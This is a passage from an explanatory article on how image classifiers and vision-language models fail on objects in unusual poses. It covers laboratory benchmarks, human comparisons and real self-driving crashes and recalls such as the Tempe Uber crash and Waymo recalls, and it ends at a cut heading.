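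Ruan and colleagues also put together MM3DTBench, a benchmark of 215 difficult images, some generated and some photographed. Each model has to pick the object's name from four options and, in a separate task, describe it freely. The table gives five of the 13 models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier:

| Model | Four options | Free description | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.3% | 47.4% | 58.4% |
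| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% | 46.5% | 52.6% |
| CogVLM | 60.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3 | 35.8% | 24.2% | 30.0% |
| LRV-Instruction | 23.7% | 13.0% | 18.4% |

Guessing among four options would give 25%. The published results don't include scores for the same objects in ordinary poses, so they rank the models on hard images but don't show how many points each lost because of the pose. The images also come from a search against other models, so they represent difficult cases rather than ordinary scenes.

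A similar group (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) has since applied the idea to lighting in *When Lighting Deceives*, searching for changes that mislead vision-language models.

### Pose or picture?

A search that rewards errors will exploit anything that causes them, including blurred edges, invented surfaces and wrong shadows. This is a serious objection to AdvDreamer, which must invent every surface the photograph doesn't show. Surface changes clearly affect some networks. When Leclerc and colleagues gave everyday objects animal-skin textures, ResNet-18's accuracy on pictures it had previously classified correctly fell by 90% to 95%. A faulty reconstruction changes the surface much less than that, but a search might find the poses in which the fault reduces accuracy most.

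The naturalness score reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. OpenCLIP's accuracy on pictures drawn from the distribution was 54.0% with the score and 48.6% without it, so some of the drop in accuracy had come from unnatural pictures. On a set of 175 images, the scoring network came within one point of human ratings on a five-point scale 68% of the time. This is not very close, since two sets of random scores would agree to within one point 52% of the time.

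The angle ranges are another reason for doubt. If yaw, pitch and roll have their usual meaning here, AdvDreamer's objects stayed roughly upright. In the videos that Abbas and Deny used, walking around upright objects lowered classifiers' accuracy by only about 5 points, whereas AdvDreamer's random changes lowered OpenCLIP's by 35. Changes in size and position may explain part of the difference, but so could flaws in the pictures.

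GPT-4o's errors suggest the same thing. In a comparison by Ruan and colleagues, it failed on 38.4% of AdvDreamer's pictures but only 4.5% of ViewFool's, and on no more than 2% of photographs people had taken of objects in varied poses. AdvDreamer may be better at finding hard poses, but ViewFool also searched for the worst viewpoints, and it used about 100 pictures of each object, so less of each picture it produced had to be made up.

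The best evidence that pose matters comes from real objects. Ruan and colleagues photographed 12 objects, ran AdvDreamer on the photographs and then recreated the resulting poses on video, collecting 3,807 frames. OpenCLIP recognised all 12 objects in the original photographs and none in the generated images, and averaged 51.3% accuracy on the video frames. The video frames contain no generated surfaces, so image-generation artefacts cannot explain the drop of nearly 49 percentage points from the original photographs.

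The average hides very large differences between the objects:

| Object | Frames that OpenCLIP labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Shoe | 100.0% |
| Laptop | 99.5% |
| Tank | 90.9% |
| Forklift | 85.0% |
| Ambulance | 68.4% |
| Airliner | 49.4% |
| Street sign | 48.2% |
| Traffic light | 47.2% |
| Police van | 25.3% |
| Fire truck | 1.0% |
| Rubbish bin | 0.4% |
| Water jug | 0.0% |

The test used so few objects, and results varied so widely between them, that a different dozen could easily have given an average 20 points higher or lower. Which objects are difficult also depends on the model. LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model that had to choose from a list of names, recognised the fire truck in 67.2% of frames but the tank in only 5.3%.

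Ruan and colleagues attribute the smaller physical effect to differences between generated and real images and to small deviations in the camera's position. The distinction matters for safety because errors caused by flaws in the generated images would never occur on a road, while errors that disappeared because the camera missed the exact pose could occur, though only rarely. The ViewFool results suggest that image quality explains at least part of the smaller effect, though replacing the rebuilt objects with the originals reduced the failure rate only from 98% to 91%. However, that comparison used a different network and placed the camera exactly.

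The physical test also had no control group of random poses. OpenCLIP might have done nearly as badly on footage of the 12 objects placed at random within the same range. The 51.3% therefore shows that the recreated poses were much harder than the original ones, but not that the search was needed to find them.

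## Have newer and larger models closed the gap with people?

Newer and larger models have closed the gap on some tasks. When Ollikka and colleagues compared people and networks on objects in unusual poses, Google's Gemini 1.5 did about as well as people, while ten other models did clearly worse. Tests from 2026 show that much newer models are still far worse than people at judging how far an object has turned and at matching different views of a scene. None of these results applies directly to the small networks inside cars and cameras.

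### People against twelve networks

Ollikka and colleagues made 147 pictures without backgrounds from 3D models of 51 kinds of object. Each object appeared once upright and in one or two unusual poses. Twenty-four people and 12 networks chose between two labels for each picture, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Five were pure vision networks, which take only pictures as input, and seven were vision-language models.

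| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
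| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

With no time limit, people took about two seconds per picture and did as well on rotated objects as on upright ones. The vision networks were almost perfect on upright objects but lost 32 points on average on rotated ones. SWAG, which was trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, still lost 30 points.

A score of 70.1% is worse than it sounds when guessing gives 50%. If a network knows the answer for a share k of the pictures and guesses on the rest, its score is

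k + (1 − k)/2

SWAG's score then corresponds to getting about 40% of the answers right without guessing, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's to about 95%. This conversion is rough, because the wrong labels were meant to be plausible and a network misled by them can score below 50%. Claude 3 Opus scored 45.8%, although with only 96 rotated pictures that could also be chance.

Gemini 1.5 Flash made only about two mistakes on the rotated objects, and people got roughly one in 90 answers wrong. These are too few errors to tell which is better. Wording the question differently also changed scores slightly on the harder half of the rotated pictures, lowering Gemini's from 95% to 91% and raising GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%.

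The two labels may have helped people and vision-language models more than pure vision networks. Someone who can't make out a rotated stretcher can look again after reading the word "stretcher". Ollikka and colleagues point out that vision-language models also receive the labels with the picture, whereas a pure vision network scores its 1,000 categories with no information about which two are the options. A car's perception system isn't given two labels to choose from either.

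### Did the selection of pictures favour people?

The team chose the poses using another network, the Noisy Student EfficientNet, which had performed best on unusual poses in Abbas and Deny's study. They rendered each object in 180 random rotations and picked one that EfficientNet recognised and one that it misclassified. It recognised six of the objects in every rotation, so the final set had 51 recognised poses but only 45 misclassified ones. Since networks tend to share errors, choosing pictures that one network gets wrong will make others look worse too.

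The team therefore compared the two groups of poses. On those that EfficientNet had recognised, people were right nearly every time, while the five vision networks averaged 80.0% and SWAG scored 82%. On those that EfficientNet had misclassified, the five networks averaged 54.2%. Selecting poses that EfficientNet misclassified therefore widened the gap, but the networks trailed people by about 20 points even on the easier pictures.

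One can estimate what a less selective test would have found. Misclassified poses made up 47% of the rotated pictures, but Ollikka and colleagues put EfficientNet's failure rate on random poses at only 14.5%. With that mix, the five networks would average

0.855 × 80.0% + 0.145 × 54.2% ≈ 76%

instead of 67%, which is still more than 20 points below people. The estimate is approximate because the 14.5% comes from a different set of objects.

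The labels still affect the comparison. The wrong label offered for each picture came from EfficientNet and was usually its mistake or its second choice. Some of these would fool few people, such as "toaster" for a canoe and "hammerhead shark" for a bow tie. People might do worse if they had to name the objects without being given labels.

Among the vision-language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32 points lower and GPT-4o 18 points lower on the poses that EfficientNet had misclassified. Both Gemini models lost less than five points, so they seem to share few of EfficientNet's weaknesses.

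### What happens when people have less time

Before the untimed test, each person did a timed one. Half of the people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds, and the others saw it for 150 milliseconds. Flickering coloured squares followed for half a second, and then the two labels appeared. The squares are a mask, which should stop the brain from processing the picture after it disappears.

People scored 20 points lower on turned objects when given 40 milliseconds, about 10 points lower when given 150 milliseconds, and no lower when given unlimited time. They did about as well as the vision networks at 40 milliseconds and were 21 points ahead at 150 milliseconds.

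The result suggests that people need extra processing to recognise an object in an unusual pose. The brain may gather more evidence from the picture, or later visual areas may send signals back to earlier ones. People may also move their eyes over the object, but Ollikka and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation, because accuracy improved so much within the first 150 milliseconds.

The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Besides having more time, people in the untimed test could see the labels from the start and had already seen the same pictures in the timed test. The comparison between 40 and 150 milliseconds avoids both problems and still shows a gain of almost 19 points on rotated objects. The mental rotation network described earlier did just as well without its repeated steps, so people's gain from extra time doesn't imply that a network would improve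 from taking several passes over a picture.

People under time pressure also made different mistakes from the networks. To measure this, the team used error consistency, which corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of pictures that two observers both get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. Suppose two networks are each right 67% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on about 56% of the pictures (0.67² + 0.33²). If they agree on 75% instead, κ is about 0.43. A κ of 0 would mean no more agreement than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 would mean that they always fail on the same pictures.

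The five vision networks were significantly more consistent with one another than with the people who saw each image for 40 milliseconds. All five mistook the stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people got it right. People had more trouble with a jellyfish, whose outline could also be that of a lampshade. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people rely more on overall structure and networks more on details. The examples reasonably support this, but the team didn't vary structure and detail separately.

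However, Bonnen and colleagues found that VGGT, the multi-view network that matched people at telling shapes apart, had trouble with many of the same pictures as people did. They sorted the trials into 30 groups by VGGT's confidence. People were right 63.0% of the time in the group where VGGT was least confident and 92.5% of the time in the group where it was most confident.

### Why high scores on public tests are hard to interpret

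Nobody outside Google knows why Gemini 1.5 did so well. It may have trained on more pictures of rotated objects than the other models, or it may have used the labels better. Ollikka and colleagues also suggest that its training data may have included material from the test, a problem called data contamination. They rendered their own pictures from 3D models on Sketchfab, a public website, so Gemini probably had not trained on those exact pictures, but it could have trained on others of the same 3D models.

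Networks with much larger training sets have scored far higher than the classifiers of 2019 on ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed in varied poses. Larger training sets probably help with pose, since Abbas and Deny found that networks trained on more images generally coped better with rotated objects. But ObjectNet has been public since 2019, so its photographs or similar ones may now be in the training data, which could also raise scores.

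Training on even a few ObjectNet photographs can make a large difference to a model's score, as Barbu and colleagues found when they retrained ResNet-152 on some of them. A modern model with a high score may have learned to handle unfamiliar poses in general, or just what ObjectNet photographs look like. Readers can't tell which from the score alone, and companies rarely publish a list of their training images. New photographs taken after a model's training has ended would be a better test.

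### Tests of orientation and viewpoint

#### Frozen vision networks

*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (December 2025) measured how well seven pre-trained vision networks could outline an object seen from a new angle. It used videos of 15 kinds of object, including sofas, sinks and toy cows, with frames 15 degrees apart. The system stored labelled patches from some frames, then labelled each patch of a new frame by finding the 30 most similar stored patches. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, where 1 is perfect.

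In the easiest condition, the system could use stored views at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees. In the hardest, it had only the view at 0 degrees and had to label frames up to 90 degrees away. DINOv3's score fell only from 0.809 to 0.773, while TIPS's fell from 0.667 to 0.462. Good features can therefore remain useful across a large change of viewpoint, but the study didn't test object naming or compare the networks with people.

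#### How far has the object turned?

Vision-language models are much better at noticing a rotation than at measuring it. *Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on comparing two views of the same product, using pictures of 73 upright products on a turntable. GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, was right 97.9% of the time about whether the product had turned. It was right 53.1% of the time about whether the turn was small, medium or large, compared with 88.9% for people and 33.3% for guessing. People also found exact angles difficult, choosing the right one of nine in 56.5% of cases, compared with 34.6% for GPT-5.4.

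Three open models that were examined more closely gave 0, 90 or 180 degrees in at least 91.8% of their answers, even though most of the true angles were different. They did the same when they received no picture. Yet a simple classifier that used the models' internal signals estimated the approximate size of the turn better than the models did, so those signals contained some information that the models didn't use in their answers.

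A broader test gave similarly poor results. In *Seeing Isn't Orienting*, Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 33,656 multiple-choice questions about orientation. The best scores were 54.2% on coarse questions, such as whether a car faces the camera, and 45.0% on questions about exact angles.

Newer models have improved on simpler judgements. *VISTA* (2026) tested models on finding the front of ten appliances and 58 of their parts from several views. GPT-4o was right in 38 of the 68 cases, and GPT-5.4 in 63.

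A model can fail to measure an angle and still name the object correctly, so these results don't contradict Gemini's success. They still matter for driving because a perception system has to determine which way another vehicle is pointing as well as what it is.

#### Newer models and several views

Some of the newest models do very badly when they have to distinguish a change in an object from a change in the camera's position. In *Same Space or Not*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed models four pictures of a simulated room from different positions and asked them to pick the one in which something in the room had changed. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

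| What changed in the room | GPT-6 Astra Pro | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects swapped places | 92.1% | 39.6% | 34.7% | 97.0% |
| An object's type or appearance | 83.2% | 42.6% | 37.6% | 97.0% |
| The whole room was mirrored | 64.4% | 24.8% | 23.8% | 95.0% |
| An object disappeared | 61.4% | 31.7% | 29.7% | 98.0% |
| An object moved | 27.2% | 14.0% | 16.0% | 71.6% |
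| An object turned | 7.2% | 5.2% | 5.8% | 76.0% |

The models did worse than chance on turned objects because the questions included misleading views, in which the camera's position made something look different although nothing had changed. The team designed these views after studying the errors of five earlier models, so the test has a bias like the one that EfficientNet introduced into Ollikka's test. GPT-6 Astra was not one of those five models and still scored only 7.2%. People saw the same views and were right about three quarters of the time.

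For a set of 100 trial questions, the team replaced the misleading view with a clear frontal one, and Astra found every swapped or missing object. So it could detect these changes but had trouble distinguishing them from the effects of viewpoint. The team did not repeat this check for turned objects.

The choice of wrong answers can greatly change such scores. *4MT-VLM* (2026) tested whether models recognise a place from a new direction. GPT-5.6 Luna was always right when the direction stayed the same, but was right only 31% of the time when it changed by 45 degrees or more, compared with 82% for a human observer. When the wrong answers showed places further from the right one, Luna's score rose from 31% to 55% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 39% to 85%.

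This helps explain why the same models look much stronger on other tests. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 55 vision benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 89.6% on reasoning about 3D scenes and multiple views, close to the human score of 94.1%, while Claude Fable 5 scored 75.2%. On general visual recognition, however, Astra scored 77.0% and people scored 98.9%.

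None of those 55 benchmarks mainly tests whether models can name everyday objects in unusual poses. Nobody seems to have published such a test of GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4. These models may match or beat Gemini 1.5's 97.7%, but that score can't replace testing them, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 35 points apart despite coming out within months of each other.

#### Tests borrowed from psychology

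In 2025, psychologists reported how GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro performed on 51 visual tests, many of which clinicians use to find impairments in patients. The models matched or beat people at naming clearly drawn objects and did well at recognising objects from different sides. But each model scored more than two standard deviations below healthy adults on 16 to 18 of the tests, which would count as an impairment in a patient. These included tests of comparing the lengths or directions of lines and identifying overlapping shapes.

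A model can therefore recognise objects very well without the basic visual skills people have. This is one reason a high score on ordinary pictures doesn't show that a model will recognise an overturned or partly hidden vehicle.

### Large models and on-board networks

Cars and security cameras often rely on small networks because they must process every picture quickly and with limited power. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves about 33 milliseconds for each, and large models can take much longer. Rasheed and colleagues found that asking GPT-6 Astra to reason more improved some results but could require up to 13 times as much computation. People took two seconds over each of Ollikka's pictures, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 28 metres in that time.

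Size also limits what a network can learn from more data. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) compared networks of three sizes on ImageNet, with the same amount of training for each. The smallest scored 61.0% with 100 billion examples, while the largest scored 70.4% with one billion. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion examples added 0.4 points to the smallest network's score. ImageNet mostly shows objects in their usual poses, so the effect on unusual poses could be larger or smaller.

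Engineers can train a small network to imitate a large one, but the small one learns only from the pictures they use. If those pictures show only upright vehicles, it may not learn to recognise overturned ones, even if the large network can. The small network's task also usually differs from the one in Ollikka's tests. It may have to find a distant lorry in a crowded street, while those tests showed one large object on a plain background and offered two possible names.

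A large model's failure also doesn't necessarily mean that a smaller on-board network will fail. Cao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small vision-language model, on 700 of their questions with explanations. Training raised its accuracy at finding the turned object from 23.9% to 58.2% on 67 new questions. GPT-6 Astra Pro, which had no such training, scored 7.2% on the full set. With the right training, an on-board network might also do better at its narrow task than a much larger general model. Engineers can find out only by testing that network, with its own cameras, on the views it will encounter.

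## What failures have been seen in road vehicles?

Classifiers often fail on an overturned bus in the laboratory, but the causes of the best-documented failures on public roads are less clear. In three of them, the car's software handled a vehicle or person badly, and the view of that vehicle or person may have contributed. Engineers' decisions about prediction, braking or the intended use of the system also helped to cause each collision.

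A driving system has to detect an object, usually label it, predict where it will go, and then decide whether to brake or steer. A mistake at any of these stages can lead to the same crash, so a collision with an odd-looking object doesn't by itself show that the perception system failed to recognise it.

### A pickup towed at an angle

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup backwards. The tow truck was driving straight ahead in a center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane to its right. A driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both cars were moving only slightly faster than the pickup, and nobody was hurt.

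Waymo described the defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle pointed to one side, so the pickup stayed at an angle to the tow truck and did not follow in its tracks. Waymo's software could wrongly predict the motion of a vehicle towed at such an angle. The software must have detected the pickup to predict its motion, so it had not missed the object.

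Waymo didn't publish the path that its software predicted, but a simple calculation shows why such a vehicle is difficult. Cars normally move in the direction they point, or directly backwards. Suppose the pickup's body was 20 degrees off the direction of the lane while the tow truck pulled it along at 10 metres a second. Software that assumed motion along the body would predict a sideways speed of

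10 × sin 20° ≈ 3.4 metres per second

This is enough to cross a whole lane in about a second. In fact, the pickup was not moving sideways. Software that modeled the pickup as an ordinary trailer, swinging in behind the tow truck, would also have predicted an empty lane.

So the pickup's pose did matter, but it caused the system to mispredict the pickup's movement and not, as far as the filing shows, to misidentify it. The classifier experiments in earlier sections don't measure this kind of error, because any network that labelled the picture "pickup" would count as correct.

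Waymo called such arrangements exceptionally rare, but two of its cars hit this one within minutes of each other because the tow truck stayed on the road and both cars had the same defect. An error that depends on an object's pose can repeat across a fleet, just as it can persist across the frames of one camera. Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December and 12 January, before it filed the recall in February.

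### Tempe: a woman pushing a bicycle

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was walking across a lit road, away from any crosswalk, with a bicycle at her left side. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. A human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise.

The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the end, but never labelled her as a pedestrian:

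| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switched between vehicle and other | switched between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
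| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Each new label made the software discard the object's earlier positions. It takes at least two positions to work out a velocity:

velocity = (new position − old position) / time between them

Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second moves 0.7 metres in half a second, enough to show that they are crossing the road. But if the label changes during that time, the software has only the new position and can't calculate the person's movement. This is why "stationary" follows nearly every change of label in the table.

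When a label lasted for two readings, the software used the woman's earlier position but still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Uber's engineers had given vehicles and bicycles the default goal of moving with the traffic in their lane. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no default goal, and the software could predict that they would cross, but only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. The woman might have survived if the software had kept labelling her as a pedestrian, or if it had kept her history when the label changed.

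There was enough room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before the impact, the car was 74 metres away and travelling at 20 metres a second (about 45 miles an hour). Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking could build up to 5 metres per second cubed. The build-up takes 1.4 seconds, during which the car covers about 26 metres and slows to 15.1 metres a second. The rest of the stop takes

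15.1² / (2 × 7) ≈ 16 metres

The total is about 42 metres, so a correct prediction at that moment would have left about 30 metres to spare. The software first predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before the impact, when only about 22 metres remained.

The car never braked hard. Uber had programmed a one-second pause in such emergencies to avoid braking hard for false alarms. After the pause, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently with 0.2 seconds left. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

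#### Was the view unusual?

Recognition failed in Tempe, and the reason may have been that the sensors picked up features of both a walking person and a bicycle, which would fit the changing labels. But the NTSB did not replay the data without the bicycle or with the woman at another angle, so nobody has shown what made the labels change. The labels in the NTSB's timeline also came from radar and lidar, so they are weak evidence about networks that classify camera images.

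Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing there away from a crosswalk. The NTSB blamed the company for failing to manage a limitation it should have anticipated.

The best evidence on the view itself comes from Thatcham Research, a British test laboratory whose results the NTSB cites. Thatcham drove a standard Volvo XC90 of the same model year towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, at the same speed and in conditions copied from the crash. The Volvo's factory-fitted automatic braking either avoided the dummy or slowed the car significantly, so a production car of the time could brake for a person pushing a bicycle, at least on a test track. Uber had switched off the factory braking system during its own tests because of possible radar interference.

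After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the label changes, and to brake even when braking would only make a collision less severe. Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). This is Uber's own estimate for a crash it had already studied in detail, so it doesn't show how the new version would handle a different person or object.

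### Williston: a lorry across the road

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h) on a divided highway near Williston, Florida. The driver had turned on Autopilot, which steers within the lane and keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead but needs a driver to supervise it. An oncoming lorry turned left across the road, and the car hit the side of its semitrailer, killing the car's driver.

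The NTSB found no record that the car had detected the lorry, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. The car gave no warning and didn't brake. The driver didn't brake either, although he could have seen the lorry for up to 10.4 seconds. During 37 minutes of driving with Autopilot, the car had sensed his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

Alcorn and colleagues mentioned this crash as a possible case of an unfamiliar view, and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017) gives good support for their suggestion. According to NHTSA, the camera system classified vehicles using a large set of rear-view images. The side of a trailer would not have counted as a true target in that set. NHTSA added that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent classification.

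This resembles the missing training views in the laboratory studies, except that the lorry was upright, in its usual pose. The system was unfamiliar with the side view of a lorry, even though drivers see it at junctions every day.

It is unclear how much the camera's training mattered, because the car braked automatically only if the camera and radar agreed. Engineers had designed the radar to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, but the trailer was crossing the car's path. The car might therefore not have braked even if the camera had recognised the trailer perfectly. With cruise control on, as it was here, the car could also brake for an object that it couldn't classify, provided that both sensors detected it.

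Tesla offered another explanation, that the system had failed to perceive a white trailer against a brightly lit sky. A witness told investigators that sun glare was not a problem, but a pale object can blend into a pale sky without glare. The NTSB recovered pictures from the car's camera, but none showed the crash. Researchers therefore can't test for the cause in the usual way, by running a network on images of the crash and on copies with a darker trailer or a different angle.

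#### Track tests of crossing traffic

Soon after the crash, NHTSA tested another Model S and a Mercedes-Benz C300 on a track. Both cars avoided a collision in most tests with a vehicle ahead in the same lane, but neither responded effectively to a realistic dummy car that crossed its path or turned in front of it.

The failure didn't require a trailer, since a dummy car was enough to cause it. But the test doesn't separate the effect of the side view from the effect of the motion, because a crossing car has both. A dummy car parked sideways across the lane would have shown its side without moving.

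An earlier NHTSA-sponsored project had found that crossing vehicles often enter the sensors' field of view so late that the system has little time to assess them. This probably mattered less at Williston, where NHTSA calculated that the trailer should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds.

The unfamiliar view may well have contributed to the crash, but the evidence does not show that a familiar one would have prevented it. The NTSB concluded that the system was not designed to identify a lorry crossing its path and did not do so. None of the dozen manufacturers that NHTSA asked had designed automatic braking for crossing traffic in models up to 2016. NHTSA closed its investigation without finding a defect. The NTSB pointed out that Tesla's manual limited automatic steering to roads without crossing traffic, but the software let drivers use it elsewhere.

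In 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit the side of another crossing semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida. The NTSB also investigated this crash. The similarity is troubling, but it leaves the same question open because this trailer was also both side-on and crossing.

### Track tests with pedestrians

Track tests, unlike crashes, let researchers change one thing at a time. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, used them to study how pedestrians' clothing affects automatic braking. It dressed a dummy in white, in black, in black with reflective strips, and in black trousers with a highly reflective jacket, according to Autobody News' *Pedestrian Safety Gear Fails to Aid Automated Crash Prevention*. It tested the 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester under different lighting. The reflective strips made some of the systems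 perform worse, Automotive Dive reported when the study came out in January 2025.

The result concerns clothing rather than pose, but it is relevant to the argument that people do not expect these errors. Road workers wear reflective strips to be easier for drivers to see at night, so few drivers would expect the strips to make a worker harder for the car to detect.

*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the American motoring organisation AAA, studied similar clothing. Testers drove at 25 miles an hour towards a robotic adult that crossed in front of the car on a closed course, by day and by night (Carrier Management, 2025). At night, the share of collisions avoided rose from 0% in 2019 to 60% in 2025. High-visibility clothing helped some systems at night and made others stop detecting the pedestrian altogether, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, so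 an average over all the cars could hide both effects.

Both organisations measured what the whole car did. When a car failed to brake, the detector may have missed the dummy, or it may have found the dummy and the software judged braking unnecessary. The IIHS study also covers only three car models.

The dummies in these tests were upright adults, so the results don't carry over to everyone on the road. A car that brakes for a walking adult may not brake for a person who has fallen, whose outline is long and low. It also may not brake for a wheelchair user, because the combination of a seated person and wheels could cause the same kind of labelling trouble as a person with a bicycle.

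The closest controlled evidence on vehicles lying on their sides is still the picture test by Alcorn and colleagues, in which a detector almost never recognised the school bus. That test also included many other poses, and the detector had no lidar or radar. The result is a reason to test whether modern cars recognise overturned vehicles, but it does not show how often they would fail.

### Recalls about scenes and actions

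Several recent recalls involve driverless cars in unusual situations but have little to do with unusual views. Some concern cars that had detected the hazard but responded incorrectly.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars had stopped or begun to stop for school buses with flashing lights, then driven on before the lights went off or the stop arm folded away. The cars had evidently responded to the buses. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's update had failed to solve the problem, because most of the violations came after it.

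Flooded roads led to a similar recall. On faster roads, Waymo's cars could detect a potentially impassable flooded lane and slow down, but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In such cases, the cars detected the hazard but responded to it wrongly.

#### Roadworks and closed lanes

Other recalls concern how a car interprets a scene. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs announcing closed ramps and into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

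Traffic cones are easy to recognise, but software could detect every cone in a row and still fail to infer that the row closes the lane. Detecting individual objects more accurately wouldn't solve that problem. Waymo's remedy improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they might be in one.

The remedy didn't end the incidents. Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company updated its software on 6 November, and that three more cars drove into lanes closed off by cones three days later. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then stopped its freeway trips nationwide.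 The resulting recall covered 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events, and was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of November.

#### Police and emergency scenes

Waymo filed another recall on the same day in November, over junctions where a person directs the traffic. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The officer was blocked from view, not seen from an unfamiliar angle. If the car dropped the instruction once it lost sight of the officer, the problem was memory, as in Tempe. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

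In another incident, a Waymo car tried to drive past a rolling road block, in which police cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold back traffic. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, treats this as a failure to understand the social side of driving. The police cars were upright and in plain sight, and a network could have labelled each one correctly without the software recognising that nobody was supposed to overtake.

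Zoox, another robotaxi company, filed a recall in 2026 involving a smoke-filled emergency scene. Smoke can hide an object or blur its outline but doesn't rotate it, so this is a problem of visibility and of knowing how to behave near an emergency.

In 2025, Waymo recalled and updated 1,212 vehicles because they could collide with chains, gates and similar barriers. These may have been recognition failures, since a chain is thin and easy to miss, but the NHTSA notice reports the collisions without giving their cause within the software.

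| Case | Did the system detect the object? | What went wrong | Role of an unusual view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup | yes | prediction of its motion | the pickup's angle made its motion hard to predict |
| Tempe | yes, but with the wrong labels | labels, prediction and braking | possible, but untested |
| Williston | no record of it | detection of crossing traffic | possible, together with the crossing motion |
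| Chains and gates | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Roadworks and closed lanes | partly; some cars missed closure signs | recognition of the closure, or priorities | no evidence of one |
| Officer directing traffic | yes, until something hid the officer | response after the officer disappeared | blocked view, not an unfamiliar one |
| School buses | yes | cars drove on too early | no evidence of one |
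| Flooded lanes | yes | cars slowed but did not stop | no evidence of one |

### What crash rates and incident reports leave out

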